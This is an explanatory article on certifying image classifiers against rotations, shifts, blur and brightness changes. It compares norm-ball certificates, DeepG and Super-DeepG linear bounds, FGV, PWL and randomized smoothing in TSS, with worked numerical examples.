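# Certified robustness to image transformations, and its limits where only people can judge the change

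## What a robustness certificate promises

Certified robustness is a field of machine learning that aims to prove that specified changes to an input leave a model's output unchanged. Most of this work is on image classifiers, which assign a picture one class from a fixed list, such as "truck", "frog" or "stop sign". Today's classifiers are neural networks. Training on example pictures sets their millions of internal numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers how a network will classify a new picture. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts how two research groups independently found in the early 2010s that changes too faint for a person to notice could make classifiers give wrong answers. Researchers proposed defences, but better attacks then weakened many of them. A proof ends that cycle, at least for the changes it covers.

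Proofs of robustness exist for some image changes, such as rotations and brightness shifts. A single number describes each of these changes, and a proof can cover every value of that number within a range. No proof covers every altered picture that a person would still put in the same class, which is the set people usually have in mind.

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. For a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the list has 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If x is the list and f is the classifier, then f(x) is the predicted class. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) defines an adversarial example for x as a second image x′ that meets two conditions: f(x′) differs from f(x), and x′ looks similar to x. A program can check the first condition, but the second has no precise definition. Engstrom and colleagues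 call writing one "extraordinarily difficult", since it would mean putting human perception into a formula.

A certificate gets around this by swapping "looks similar" for an explicit set. The perturbation set S(x) contains the altered versions of x over which someone claims a guarantee. The claim is

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x),

and a certificate is a proof of that claim, or a statement of it with a stated probability of error.

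### Norm balls and a shifted edge

S(x) is usually a norm ball, the set of all images within some distance ε of x. A norm measures how much two lists of numbers differ. The L∞ norm takes the largest change at any one pixel, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, a common L∞ limit is ε = 0.031, or about eight steps on the 256-step scale of a digital image. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, it is 0.3. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) uses both values.

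Two images that are close enough in norm do look alike. The converse fails, and a very small example shows how badly. Take six pixels in a row that cross a sharp edge from black to white, and move the edge one pixel to the right:

before: 0 0 0 1 1 1
after: 0 0 0 0 1 1

Only the fourth pixel differs, but it differs by 1, the most a pixel can change. The L∞ distance is therefore 1, about 32 times the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031. The L2 distance is also large. In a 32-by-32 greyscale image with such an edge running from top to bottom, 32 pixels change by 1, so the L2 distance is √32, or about 5.7. Changing all 1,024 pixels by 0.031 gives an L2 distance of only about 1. A person comparing the two pictures would at most notice that the edge had moved by a thirty-second of the image's width.

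Even most shifts of less than a pixel exceed a budget of 0.031. If the edge moves by a fraction t of a pixel and the computer fills in the new value by linear interpolation, the edge pixel changes by t, so the budget allows a shift of about a thirtieth of a pixel.

Enlarging the ball does not work either. At ε = 1 it contains every possible image. Even at ε = 0.5, which a half-pixel shift requires, every ball contains the same uniform mid-grey picture. The balls around a truck and a frog therefore overlap, so no classifier can label the two images differently and keep each label constant throughout its ball.

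The conclusion also holds for photographs, which have softer edges than this toy example. Rowe and colleagues scaled, rotated and shifted the images of the CIFAR-10 test set and measured the distance between each original and its altered copy. No copy fell inside the usual norm balls around its original. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) makes the same point with a shifted MNIST digit.

The gap matters for trained networks too. Rowe and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained to resist L∞ changes. It kept 92.7% accuracy under a strong L∞ attack, but only 0.6% when they searched over rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding network scored 18.5% under that search, compared with 25.9% for a network with no robustness training. A single pair of networks is limited evidence, but there is no sign in these results that resistance to small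 pixel changes carries over to rotation.

### Changes that a few numbers describe

A more natural set starts from the change itself. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, write a transformation as a function φ(x, α), which takes an image and a parameter α and returns the altered image. For rotation, α is an angle. For a simple brightness change it is the amount added to every pixel, and a rotation followed by a shift needs three numbers. This is a parameterized transformation, and a range for α turns it into a perturbation set. With rotations of up to 10 degrees either way, the claim becomes

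f(φ(x, α)) = f(x) for every α from −10° to 10°.

As the angle varies, the rotated versions of x form a thin curve in the space of all possible images. The curve can extend far from x and still contain only rotations of x, while a ball that extends as far would contain every image within that distance, including a solid mid-grey one.

A rotation has only one number to vary, so the obvious check is to try many angles. Engstrom and colleagues tried 31 angles between −30° and 30°, combined with five horizontal and five vertical shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the image, for 775 versions of each picture. When a picture counted as correct only if the classifier got every version right, accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10, and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes.

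So the grid is a good way to find failures, but it cannot show that there are none. Thirty-one angles over that range lie two degrees apart, and a network that errs only between 6.2° and 6.9° passes at both 6° and 8°. A finer grid has smaller gaps, but some always remain because the range is continuous. Closing them requires a bound on how much can change between one tested angle and the next. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified geometric robustness* that bounds fitted to the pixels at sampled angles may also fail between the samples.

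Testing individual angles can prove robustness in one case. Digital images have whole-number pixel positions and brightness levels, so after rounding, many nearby angles give exactly the same picture. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, work out where the rounded picture changes and test one angle from each stretch in between. This is a proof because it tests every distinct picture. For a 299-by-299 image and rotations of up to two degrees either way, it takes up to 95,496 angles, spaced about 0.00004 degrees apart on average. That count is for one photograph and one parameter, and each further parameter multiplies it.

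Replacing the grid with a cleverer search still doesn't certify robustness. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested software that estimates an aircraft's position from a camera image of the runway, and counted an error above 1,000 metres as a failure. They first used a gradient search, which keeps adjusting the camera's roll angle in whichever direction increases the error. At most distances from the runway, it reached the experiment's 45-degree limit without finding a failure. They then used a global search, which divides the whole range into boxes and keeps splitting the promising ones. It made more than 90% of images fail at a roll of around 15 degrees close to the runway and around 30 degrees farther out. Both tests used the same software, so the gradient search had missed failures, and its results alone would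 have made the software look more robust than it was. Even the global search has a guarantee only in the limit of endless splitting, and only if the error varies smoothly enough. Theau and Ducoffe propose passing the regions it singles out to formal verifiers.

### Kinds of guarantee, and how to count them

A certification method is sound if it never certifies an image when the property fails, and complete if it always certifies when the property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that never certifies any image is sound. Achieving both is hard because the problem is NP-complete for common networks, and the known exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that complete methods have trouble scaling to modern networks. Most practical methods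 therefore give up completeness and answer either "certified" or "unknown". An "unknown" can mean that the property fails, or that it holds but the method's proof was too loose to show it.

Guarantees can also be either deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic certificate is a proof in the ordinary sense. A probabilistic one relies on random sampling and may be false with a small stated probability. The main example is randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over randomly altered copies of the image. Mangal and colleagues report that certificates on a public leaderboard are expected to have at least 99.9% confidence. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample led the method to issue a certificate it should have withheld. A correct certificate covers every image in S(x), so the figure does not mean that up to 0.1% of those images may get a different class.

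The standard score is certified accuracy, the share of test images that are both classified correctly and certified. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right. Of those 900, 780 survive the best known attack, and a sound deterministic method certifies 600. Certified accuracy is then 60%, and the true share of images that are both correctly classified and robust is between 60% and 78%. A new attack can lower the upper bound and a tighter proof can raise the lower one, but no attack can reduce the lower bound below 60%.

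### What the proof leaves out

A certificate guarantees only that the classifier's prediction stays the same near an image x. Brau and colleagues observe that if the prediction for x is wrong, it stays wrong nearby. Certified accuracy addresses part of this problem by counting only images whose original prediction matches the label. It cannot show that the prediction is also right for the altered images, because they have no labels of their own.

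Let the labelling oracle O be the ideal human judgment that gives each image its class or declares it unclassifiable. The label-preserving set of x is then the set of all images x′ to which O gives the same class as x. For a certificate to mean that the classifier is right about x′, three equalities have to hold in a row:

f(x′) = f(x) = O(x) = O(x′).

The certificate establishes that the classifier's prediction is the same for every image in S(x), and the test label establishes that this prediction is correct for x. That every image in S(x) has the same true label as x is an assumption. Mangal and colleagues state it as a condition of their theorem that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the norm ball. Where the assumption fails, a valid certificate guarantees that the classifier is wrong on some image in S(x). *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance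 and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies norm-bounded changes that alter the true label in this way.

A rotation certificate, like a norm-ball certificate, assumes that every change it covers leaves the correct label the same. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, so a classifier certified to give the same answer at every angle would mislabel the 9. Engstrom and colleagues limited rotations to 30 degrees and shifts to a tenth of the image to preserve visual similarity, and they chose those limits by eye rather than deriving them from a theorem. For a transformation with one or two parameters, this takes little human effort, because someone can set the limits once and the rest of the work is mathematical.

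### Answer flips in current models

Much of the evidence so far comes from older and smaller networks, but newer, larger ones can still be sensitive to small shifts. *Lost in Translation* (2024) tested modern image encoders with shifts that imitate a slight turn of the camera, so that new scenery enters at the border. One test checked whether an image kept the same nearest match, among 1,300 pictures of the same class, after a one-pixel shift, which is a stricter requirement than keeping the same class. For DINOv2, the most accurate model in the comparison, fewer than 63% of images kept their match under every allowed one-pixel shift.

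More recent figures concern vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In February 2026, Wani, Suglia and colleagues tested the small open model Qwen3-VL-2B on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from the SEEDBench benchmark (*Same Answer, Different Representations*). Because the model picks from a short list of options, it is in effect a classifier. They altered each picture in several ways, including shifting it sideways by up to 16 pixels, padding or cropping it by up to the same amount, rescaling it slightly, and rotating it by 30 degrees either way. For 37.6% of the images, at least one alteration changed the answer.

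That total also counts text written onto the picture. One kind of overlay named an option the model had not chosen, such as "Answer is B", and this alone flipped 23.9% of images. Few people would call that a natural change. Shifts flipped 16.8%, padding and cropping 16.9%, and rotation 16.6%, so geometric changes together must have flipped between 16.9% and 37.6%. These results come from a coarse grid with only two rotation angles, and the images that did not flip have no guarantee of any kind.

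Larger models did not do better either. The total was 47.6% for the 4-billion-parameter version of the same model and 39.7% for the 8-billion one. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it rose from 47.1% to 67.1% between the 4- and 12-billion versions. Accuracy on unaltered pictures improved in each case. (The study tested only open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so the numbers are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.) In a set of about 3,500 images, shifts turned a right answer into a wrong one 694 times and a wrong answer into a right one 618 times. These changes nearly cancel out in average accuracy, but a certificate would fail in both cases because it requires the answer to stay the same, whether right or wrong.

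The unchanged-class assumption also comes up here. A truck rotated by 30 degrees is still a truck, but the rotation may change the right answer to a question about which object is to the left of another. Wani and colleagues concede that such spatial questions are a partial exception to their claim that the alterations preserve meaning. As a check, they altered 100 pictures from another dataset in ways that cannot move anything in the scene. Blur flipped 8.0% of the answers and JPEG compression 7.4%, while changes of brightness and contrast flipped at most 1.8%. The sample is small, but a change in layout cannot explain these flips.

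## Linear bounds on rotated pixels in DeepG and Super-DeepG

For rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, the formula that computes a transformed pixel also yields the bound that closes the gaps between test angles. DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues presented in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* in 2019, uses the formula to enclose each pixel's value between two straight lines. A verifier, which is a program that bounds a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs, then starts from these lines. In April 2026 Cohen and colleagues published Super-DeepG, which keeps DeepG's mathematics and replaces its slowest parts. Both tools give deterministic certificates.

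### The path of one pixel

Software that rotates an image works backwards. For each pixel of the new image, it computes which point of the original lands there. If x and y are the pixel's position relative to the centre of the image, and θ is the angle of rotation, that source point is

(x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ).

This step is the inverse rotation, and it is the only step that changes for scaling, translation and shearing. To scale by a factor λ, the software divides both coordinates by λ. To translate, it subtracts the shift, and to shear by m, it replaces x with x − my.

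Source points seldom fall exactly on a pixel, so the software blends the four surrounding ones. Let u be the fraction of the way the point lies across its grid square, v the fraction of the way up, and a, b, c and d the values at the bottom left, bottom right, top left and top right corners. Bilinear interpolation gives the new pixel the value

(1 − u)(1 − v)a + u(1 − v)b + (1 − u)vc + uvd.

As θ grows from 0 to 10 degrees, the source point for the pixel ten places to the right of the centre moves along an arc. So u and v follow sines and cosines, and because the formula multiplies them together, the pixel's value follows a curve as the angle changes. At about 5.7 degrees the source point crosses into the next grid square, where the formula uses a different set of four pixels, so the curve can have a kink there.

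The same happens in every pixel, so the rotated copies of an image form a curve, not a straight line. The image halfway between the copies at −10 and 10 degrees is a double exposure, not a rotation of the original. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* that when a verifier that works with linear bounds certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every mixture of them. For a wide range of angles, the mixtures can include pictures of a different class, and the pass then has to fail even if the network classifies every actual rotation correctly.

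### Three steps to a bound that holds at every angle

The simplest way to enclose the curve is to record the lowest and highest value each pixel can take. These interval bounds are easy to compute, but they discard how the pixel's value depends on the angle θ. DeepG keeps this dependence by bounding the value with a lower and an upper line in θ, which makes it a linear relaxation.

Suppose a pixel has the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 at rotation angles θ of 0, 5 and 10 degrees. DeepG first fits a lower line that stays at or below every sampled value and lies as close to them as possible on average. Here that line is 0.2 + 0.04θ, which touches the values at 0 and 10 degrees and lies 0.1 below the value at 5 degrees. The upper line, 0.3 + 0.04θ, touches the middle value and lies 0.1 above the other two.

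So far the lines are only known to hold at three angles, and the pixel could still dip below the lower line at, say, 8 degrees. The second step limits how fast the residual r(θ), the difference between the pixel's value and the lower line, can change. A Lipschitz constant L for the residual is an upper limit on its change per degree. DeepG derives L from the slope of the pixel formula, by inserting the whole range of angles and working out the smallest and largest value each part of the formula can take. The result is never smaller than the true maximum slope, but it may be larger. The slope doesn't exist at kinks, but *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is enough to bound the slope wherever it exists. The paper's method computes a bound for each grid square and takes the largest.

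In the third step, DeepG divides the range into subintervals and computes the residual at the midpoint of each. In a subinterval of width w with midpoint m, no angle is further than w/2 from m, so the residual cannot fall below

r(m) − L · w/2.

The smallest of these numbers over all subintervals is a lower limit for the whole range. Adding it to the line gives a bound that holds at every angle. The table shows this calculation for the example pixel, with an assumed L of 0.04 per degree and assumed midpoint residuals in the last two rows.

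| Subinterval width | L · w/2 | Smallest midpoint residual | Shift | Corrected lower line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 + 0.04θ |
| 5° | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.16 + 0.04θ |
| 2.5° | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.18 + 0.04θ |

The second column is the worst-case correction term, the most by which the shift can exceed the shift required for the pixel. Halving the width of the subintervals halves this term. To reduce it to a tolerance ε, the number of subintervals N must be at least L times the width of the range, divided by 2ε. For the example pixel and ε = 0.01, N must be at least 20. Real pixels can be much steeper. The largest L that Cohen and colleagues used for rotated MNIST images is about 0.5 per degree, which would require about 250 subintervals for the same range and tolerance.

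Balunović and colleagues give a worked example for one pixel of an MNIST image rotated by between 0 and 45 degrees. The fitted lower line was 1.07 − 0.90φ, with φ in radians, and the correction moved it down to 0.97 − 0.90φ.

DeepG picks its sample angles at random, but its certificate is not probabilistic because the third step can correct any line. An unlucky sample only makes the bound looser. Cohen and colleagues remark that one could therefore even consider the fitting step useless, although it clearly improves precision in their experiments. Balunović and colleagues also prove that, with enough samples, the area between the curve and the corrected line comes as close as desired, up to the tolerance ε, to the smallest area any single line can achieve.

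### From pixel bounds to a class margin

A verifier carries these lines through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron first computes a weighted sum of its inputs. For a lower bound on the sum, the verifier uses the lower line of every input with a positive weight and the upper line of every input with a negative weight.

The link to the angle helps when a neuron combines pixels. Suppose two pixels both stay between 0.18 + 0.04θ and 0.34 + 0.04θ, and a neuron subtracts one from the other. The 0.04θ cancels, so the difference lies between −0.16 and 0.16. With interval bounds of 0.2 to 0.6 for each pixel, the verifier would have to allow for one pixel at its darkest while the other is at its brightest, so the difference could range from −0.4 to 0.4.

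Most of these networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. If a sum is always positive or always negative, ReLU is a straight line over its range and adds no slack to the bounds. If the sum z can run from −1 to 3, ReLU bends at 0, so the verifier has to enclose it between two lines, for example 0 and 0.75(z + 1). Each such enclosure adds some slack, which builds up from layer to layer.

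The last layer gives a score for each class. The verifier subtracts the highest possible score of each rival class from the lowest possible score of the correct one. If the smallest of these margins is positive, the predicted class cannot change anywhere in the range. For example, if the correct class scores at least 4.1 and its rivals score at most 3.6, the certified margin is 0.5. If one rival could reach 4.3, the verifier returns "unknown".

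Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG's linear bounds with interval bounds, using the same verifier, on small networks of 9,618 neurons for MNIST and 45,216 for CIFAR-10. For rotations of up to ±30 degrees on MNIST, interval bounds certified 7 of 100 images and DeepG certified 86. For rotations of up to ±10 degrees on CIFAR-10, interval bounds certified 21 and DeepG 65. For shifts of up to two pixels in both directions on MNIST, interval bounds certified none of the 100 images and DeepG certified 77.

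The 77% result depended heavily on how the network was trained. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 12%. Adding randomly shifted images to the training data raised this to 46.5%, and adding training against pixel noise raised it to 77%. Balunović and colleagues attribute the last gain to the relaxation. The slack around each pixel acts like noise, so a network that tolerates noise is easier to certify, even though that tolerance may not protect it against rotation.

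They also tried larger networks, for rotations of up to 2 degrees. On a network with 312,000 neurons, DeepG certified 91.1% of the images tested, at an average of 528 seconds per image. A network with 558,000 neurons took 1,652 seconds per image. Computing the pixel bounds took only about 25 of those seconds, so the verifier was the bottleneck. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) used a faster verifier on smaller networks and found that computing the pixel bounds was the bottleneck.

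### Splitting the range

No practical method certifies 60 degrees of rotation in one pass. All of them cut the range into slices, compute new bounds for each slice, and run the verifier once per slice. The certificate holds for the whole range if every slice passes. (These slices are separate from the subintervals of the correction step, which divide each slice further without any extra run of the verifier.)

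Narrow slices help because a short piece of the curve is nearly straight, so the lines fit it closely, and because the mixtures of images within it look much more like real rotations. On the MNIST network, DeepG certified 86 of 100 images with slices of 6 degrees and 98 with slices of 1 degree. The network classifies only 98 of the 100 images correctly, so all of the "unknown" answers at 6 degrees came from loose bounds. The narrower slices raised the time per image from 48 to 211 seconds on Cohen and colleagues' machine.

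### What Super-DeepG replaces

DeepG is slow in two places. The fitting step calls a general-purpose linear program solver once for every pixel. The correction step runs an adaptive search that keeps splitting the subinterval with the worst bound until the tolerance is met. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast when they apply the same arithmetic to thousands of numbers at once. Both methods suit them badly because the number of steps differs from pixel to pixel.

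Super-DeepG replaces the solver with a short calculation that uses only subtraction, division and comparison. The best lower line must touch at least one sampled value, since otherwise raising it slightly would improve the fit. The tool therefore looks for the best lower line through each sample. In the example above, the slopes from the value at 0 degrees to the other two are 0.06 and 0.04. A line steeper than 0.04 would rise above the value at 10 degrees, so the best line through the first value is 0.2 + 0.04θ. No lower line passes through the middle value, because it would need a slope of at least 0.06 to stay below the first value and at most 0.02 to stay below the last. The best line through the value at 10 degrees is again 0.2 + 0.04θ, which matches the solver's answer.

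For the correction step, Super-DeepG uses equal subintervals and sets their number in advance with the formula for N. This does extra computation on parts of the interval that an adaptive search would soon drop, but a GPU can evaluate all the midpoints for all the pixels at once.

With matched settings, Super-DeepG cut the time per image for 30-degree rotations on MNIST from DeepG's 210.72 seconds to 0.40, a factor of about 526. For 10-degree rotations on CIFAR-10, it cut the time from 2,389.70 seconds to 7.58, a factor of 315. The smallest speedup was about 27 times, for scaling and shearing on MNIST. Super-DeepG certified at least as many images as DeepG in every comparison. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on a 20-core processor and Super-DeepG on a GPU, although the redesign was meant to make GPU use possible. Cohen and colleagues also note that DeepG ran more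 slowly on their machine than in the original paper.

Super-DeepG is fast enough to use on a harder dataset, TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Cohen and colleagues used a network with five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, which is very small compared with the vision models now in use. It had no special training for geometric changes and classified 59 of the 100 test images correctly. Super-DeepG certified 18 of the 100 for rotations of up to 5 degrees, in 3.73 seconds per image, with slices of 0.02 degrees. The other 41 correctly classified images remain "unknown" for rotation. Super-DeepG also certified 36 images for scaling and 48 for shearing, each by up to 2%.

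### Other trades between tightness and speed

VeriVis, a tool by Pei and colleagues, has no slack because it tests one angle for each distinct rounded picture. It also needs no access to the network's internals, so Pei and colleagues could run it on five commercial image-recognition services. Across the systems and changes they tested, it verified about 31.7% of images on average. But the number of distinct pictures can grow as fast as the cube of the image size, and the model must be run on each one. DeepG does not round pixel values, so it must cover infinitely many pictures and cannot test them one by one.

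Mohapatra and colleagues' Semantify-NN instead writes the image change as extra layers in front of the network, so that an existing verifier can process the combined network with the angle or brightness as its input. This works well for brightness and contrast. With a brightness change b and a contrast change c, a pixel x becomes (1 + c)x + b, cut off at 0 and 1, which two ReLU functions can express exactly.

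Rotation is much harder to write this way because each original pixel influences a given new pixel only over a tiny range of angles, within which its weight rises and falls sharply. Mohapatra and colleagues found that good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 would take about 40,000 slices. To avoid this, they cut each half-degree slice into 100 parts, computed the range of every neuron for each part, and merged the ranges to build one shared set of bounds. On a fully connected MNIST network, the average certified angle was 46.2 degrees, while a grid search found failures at 51.4 degrees on average. The gap was much wider on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, at 10.7 and 30.8 degrees. These angles only concern a change to one randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to rule out than a change to any wrong class.

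The Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) of Yang and colleagues is the method most focused on speed. It uses plain interval bounds and compensates for their looseness by using very many slices. The interpolation weights depend on the angles and the image size but not on the pixel values, so FGV computes them once and reuses them for every image. Typically more than 99% of the weights are zero, and FGV stores only the rest. Yang and colleagues report that FGV is between 60 and 42,600 times faster than DeepG.

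That made it fast enough to use during training. Each training step takes a small random range of angles, computes the worst scores the bounds allow, and adjusts the network to improve them. The resulting MNIST network reached 94.2% certified accuracy for 30-degree rotations, measured on all 10,000 test images. The same training was also applied to a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. For rotations of up to 2 degrees, the certified range of steering angles for an ordinarily trained network was 180 degrees wide, which covers every possible answer. With the new training, the range shrank to 5.43 degrees, and the average error on unaltered images fell from 6.07 to 5.36 degrees.

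Without that training, FGV certifies far fewer images. Cohen and colleagues ran it on the CIFAR-10 network that came with DeepG, and for 10-degree rotations it levelled off at 23 certified images out of 100, however narrow the slices, while Super-DeepG certified 65. On networks trained for FGV, the two tools certify about the same share, and FGV is usually faster. The special training can also reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues' TinyImageNet network for 5-degree rotations classified 26.0% of images correctly and had 13.1% certified accuracy, both below the figures for the ordinary network that Super-DeepG handled. The architectures differ, and 100 images is a small sample, so I would not rely on the exact gap.

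The piecewise-linear method (PWL) of Batten and colleagues instead adds more lines to the bounds. In the example with values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, a single upper line leaves a gap above at least one value. The lower of the two lines 0.2 + 0.06θ and 0.4 + 0.02θ at each angle touches all three. Using both lines halves the area between the upper and lower bounds, before any correction. The verifier has to support such constraints, and Batten and colleagues used one based on mixed-integer programming, which is precise but hard to scale.

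On the MNIST rotation test, PWL certified 92.9% of correctly classified images, against 87.8% for DeepG. Only part of this gain came from the extra lines, since Batten and colleagues' verifier already reached 90.8% with single lines. Adding lines also has a limited benefit, because they can only approach the set of all mixtures of the rotated pixel values, while narrower slices make that set smaller.

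The next table compares the methods on DeepG's MNIST network for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Cohen and colleagues could not run PWL, so its row gives the published results, which come from different hardware.

| Method | Slice width | Certified, of 100 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 0.0025° | 70 | 2.81 |
| DeepG | 6° | 86 | 48.38 |
| PWL | 6° | 91 | 28.3 |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86 | 1.14 |
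| DeepG | 1° | 98 | 210.72 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98 | 0.40 |

Super-DeepG's two times come from different settings, with 1,000 sampled angles per slice in the 6-degree run and only 10 in the 1-degree run. With 10 samples at 6 degrees, it still certified 86 images and took 0.13 seconds for each. At the same sample count, the 1-degree slices took about three times as long and certified 12 more images. On this network, at least, moderately tight bounds on many slices certified more images than very tight bounds on a few.

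### Blur, where the set is a straight line

Some image changes, such as blur, don't need this fitting. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, using a small table of weights called the kernel. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) describes the strength of a blur with one number, z. The kernel leaves the image unchanged at z = 0 and applies the full blur at z = 1, and each weight changes linearly with z in between.

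For diagonal motion blur with a 3-by-3 kernel, the centre pixel has weight 1 − 2z/3, and two opposite diagonal neighbours have weight z/3 each. If the pixel is 0.9 and those neighbours are 0.3 and 0.6, its blurred value is 0.9 − 0.3z. This is linear in z, so there is no residual to bound. The blurred images form a straight segment between the sharp picture and the fully blurred one, and every mixture of them is also in the set, so only the network's layers need a relaxation.

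An earlier method allowed every kernel of a given size with weights between 0 and 1, and treated each pixel as varying independently. Brückner and Lomuscio report that it verified between 0% and 30% of images on small networks, even with 3-by-3 kernels. On the networks they tested, it verified nothing, while their method certified most cases with small kernels and weak blur. Their claim is much narrower, though, because it covers only blends of a sharp and a blurred picture. Such a blend is a kind of double exposure, whereas a camera that shakes half as far produces a shorter streak. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) returns to a broader set of kernels and combines them with independent pixel noise.

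### Several parameters at once

Rotation, scaling and shearing have one parameter each, and translation has two. With more than one parameter, the lower line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Dividing the range of each of d parameters into N parts gives N^d cells for the correction step. With N = 250, there are 250 cells for one parameter, 62,500 for two and about 15.6 million for three. The worst-case correction also becomes a sum with one term for each parameter, so keeping the total the same requires dividing every range more finely.

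The number of slices also multiplies with each added parameter. Cohen and colleagues certified shifts of up to one pixel in each direction using slices of 0.2 by 0.2 pixels, which takes 100 verifier runs. DeepG took 461 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 1.34. Adding rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, in 1-degree slices, would raise the 100 runs to 6,000. Subdividing this way is even less practical for a moving camera, whose position and orientation take six numbers.

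Bounds also tend to get looser as changes combine. DeepG certified 86 of 100 MNIST images for 30-degree rotations, but only 34 for a mix of 5% scaling, 5-degree rotation, 5% contrast and a slight brightness change. Testing 100 random versions of each image found no failures for that mix. This is a weak search, but it suggests that most of the missing certificates are due to loose bounds rather than a fragile network.

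Two recent methods search the parameter space directly and treat the network as part of the function to bound. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (2023) looks for the worst combination of transformations without access to the network's internals, and bases its guarantee on Lipschitz theory. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, run a single curve through the whole parameter space, reducing a problem with several parameters to one with a single parameter. Their method estimates during the search how fast the network's output can change along the curve. They acknowledge that the search might settle on a local minimum and wrongly report an image as robust, so Cohen and colleagues class the method as unsound.

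## Randomized smoothing over transformation parameters in TSS

Most of the methods described so far compute bounds layer by layer, which has limited them to small networks. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over the network's predictions on randomly altered copies of an image, needs no access to the layers. TSS (transformation-specific smoothing) adapts it to brightness changes, blur and rotation. In 2021, TSS produced the first worst-case certificates for such changes on standard ImageNet photographs. The certificates are probabilistic and apply to the result of the vote, which can differ from the network's prediction for a single image.

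### A vote over noisy copies

Smoothing began with noise on the pixels. Take any classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image x, and returns the class that f gives most often:

g(x) = the class c for which the probability that f(x + noise) = c is largest.

A faint change, chosen with care, can push x over a boundary where f switches class. It has much less effect on g, because the noisy copies of the changed image are almost the same collection of pictures as the noisy copies of x. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much less. Suppose that under the noise f gives the top class with probability at least p_A, and any other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns the same class for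 every image within L2 distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the centre, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so the base classifier can be a network of any size and design. The bound R cannot be increased without knowing more about f, because for any change larger than R, the vote flips for some base classifier with the same two probabilities.

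Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 new copies to count how often the network predicted that class. If the network labels about 90,300 of them "truck", a standard statistical bound puts p_A above 0.90 with 99.9% confidence. They set p_B to 1 minus that lower bound. If the lower bound does not exceed one half, the method abstains.

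On ImageNet this gave 49% certified accuracy for L2 changes below 0.5, at a time when no layer-by-layer method could handle the dataset. But the perturbation set is still a norm ball, and it is too small to contain even the one-pixel shift of a sharp edge described earlier.

### Noise in the parameter

TSS randomizes the parameter of the transformation instead of adding separate noise to each pixel. To certify robustness to brightness changes, it repeatedly draws one random number, adds it to every pixel, and classifies the result. Each copy is a lighter or darker version of the same photograph, without any added grain. In general, for a transformation φ with random parameter ε, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier f is most likely to assign to the transformed image φ(x, ε).

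If someone has already changed the image by an amount α, the random parameters that reach f follow a different distribution. The main theorem of Li and colleagues bounds how much this can change the vote. The parameter values at which f gives the top class have a total probability of at least p_A under the original distribution, but nobody knows which values they are. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, the worst case is that they are the values that lose the most probability when the distribution changes. The same argument limits how much any rival class can gain. If the lowest possible share of the top class still exceeds the highest possible share of every rival, the top class still wins the vote.

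For Gaussian noise and changes that simply add up, the theorem gives the earlier formula again, with the size of the parameter in place of the pixel distance:

|α| < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

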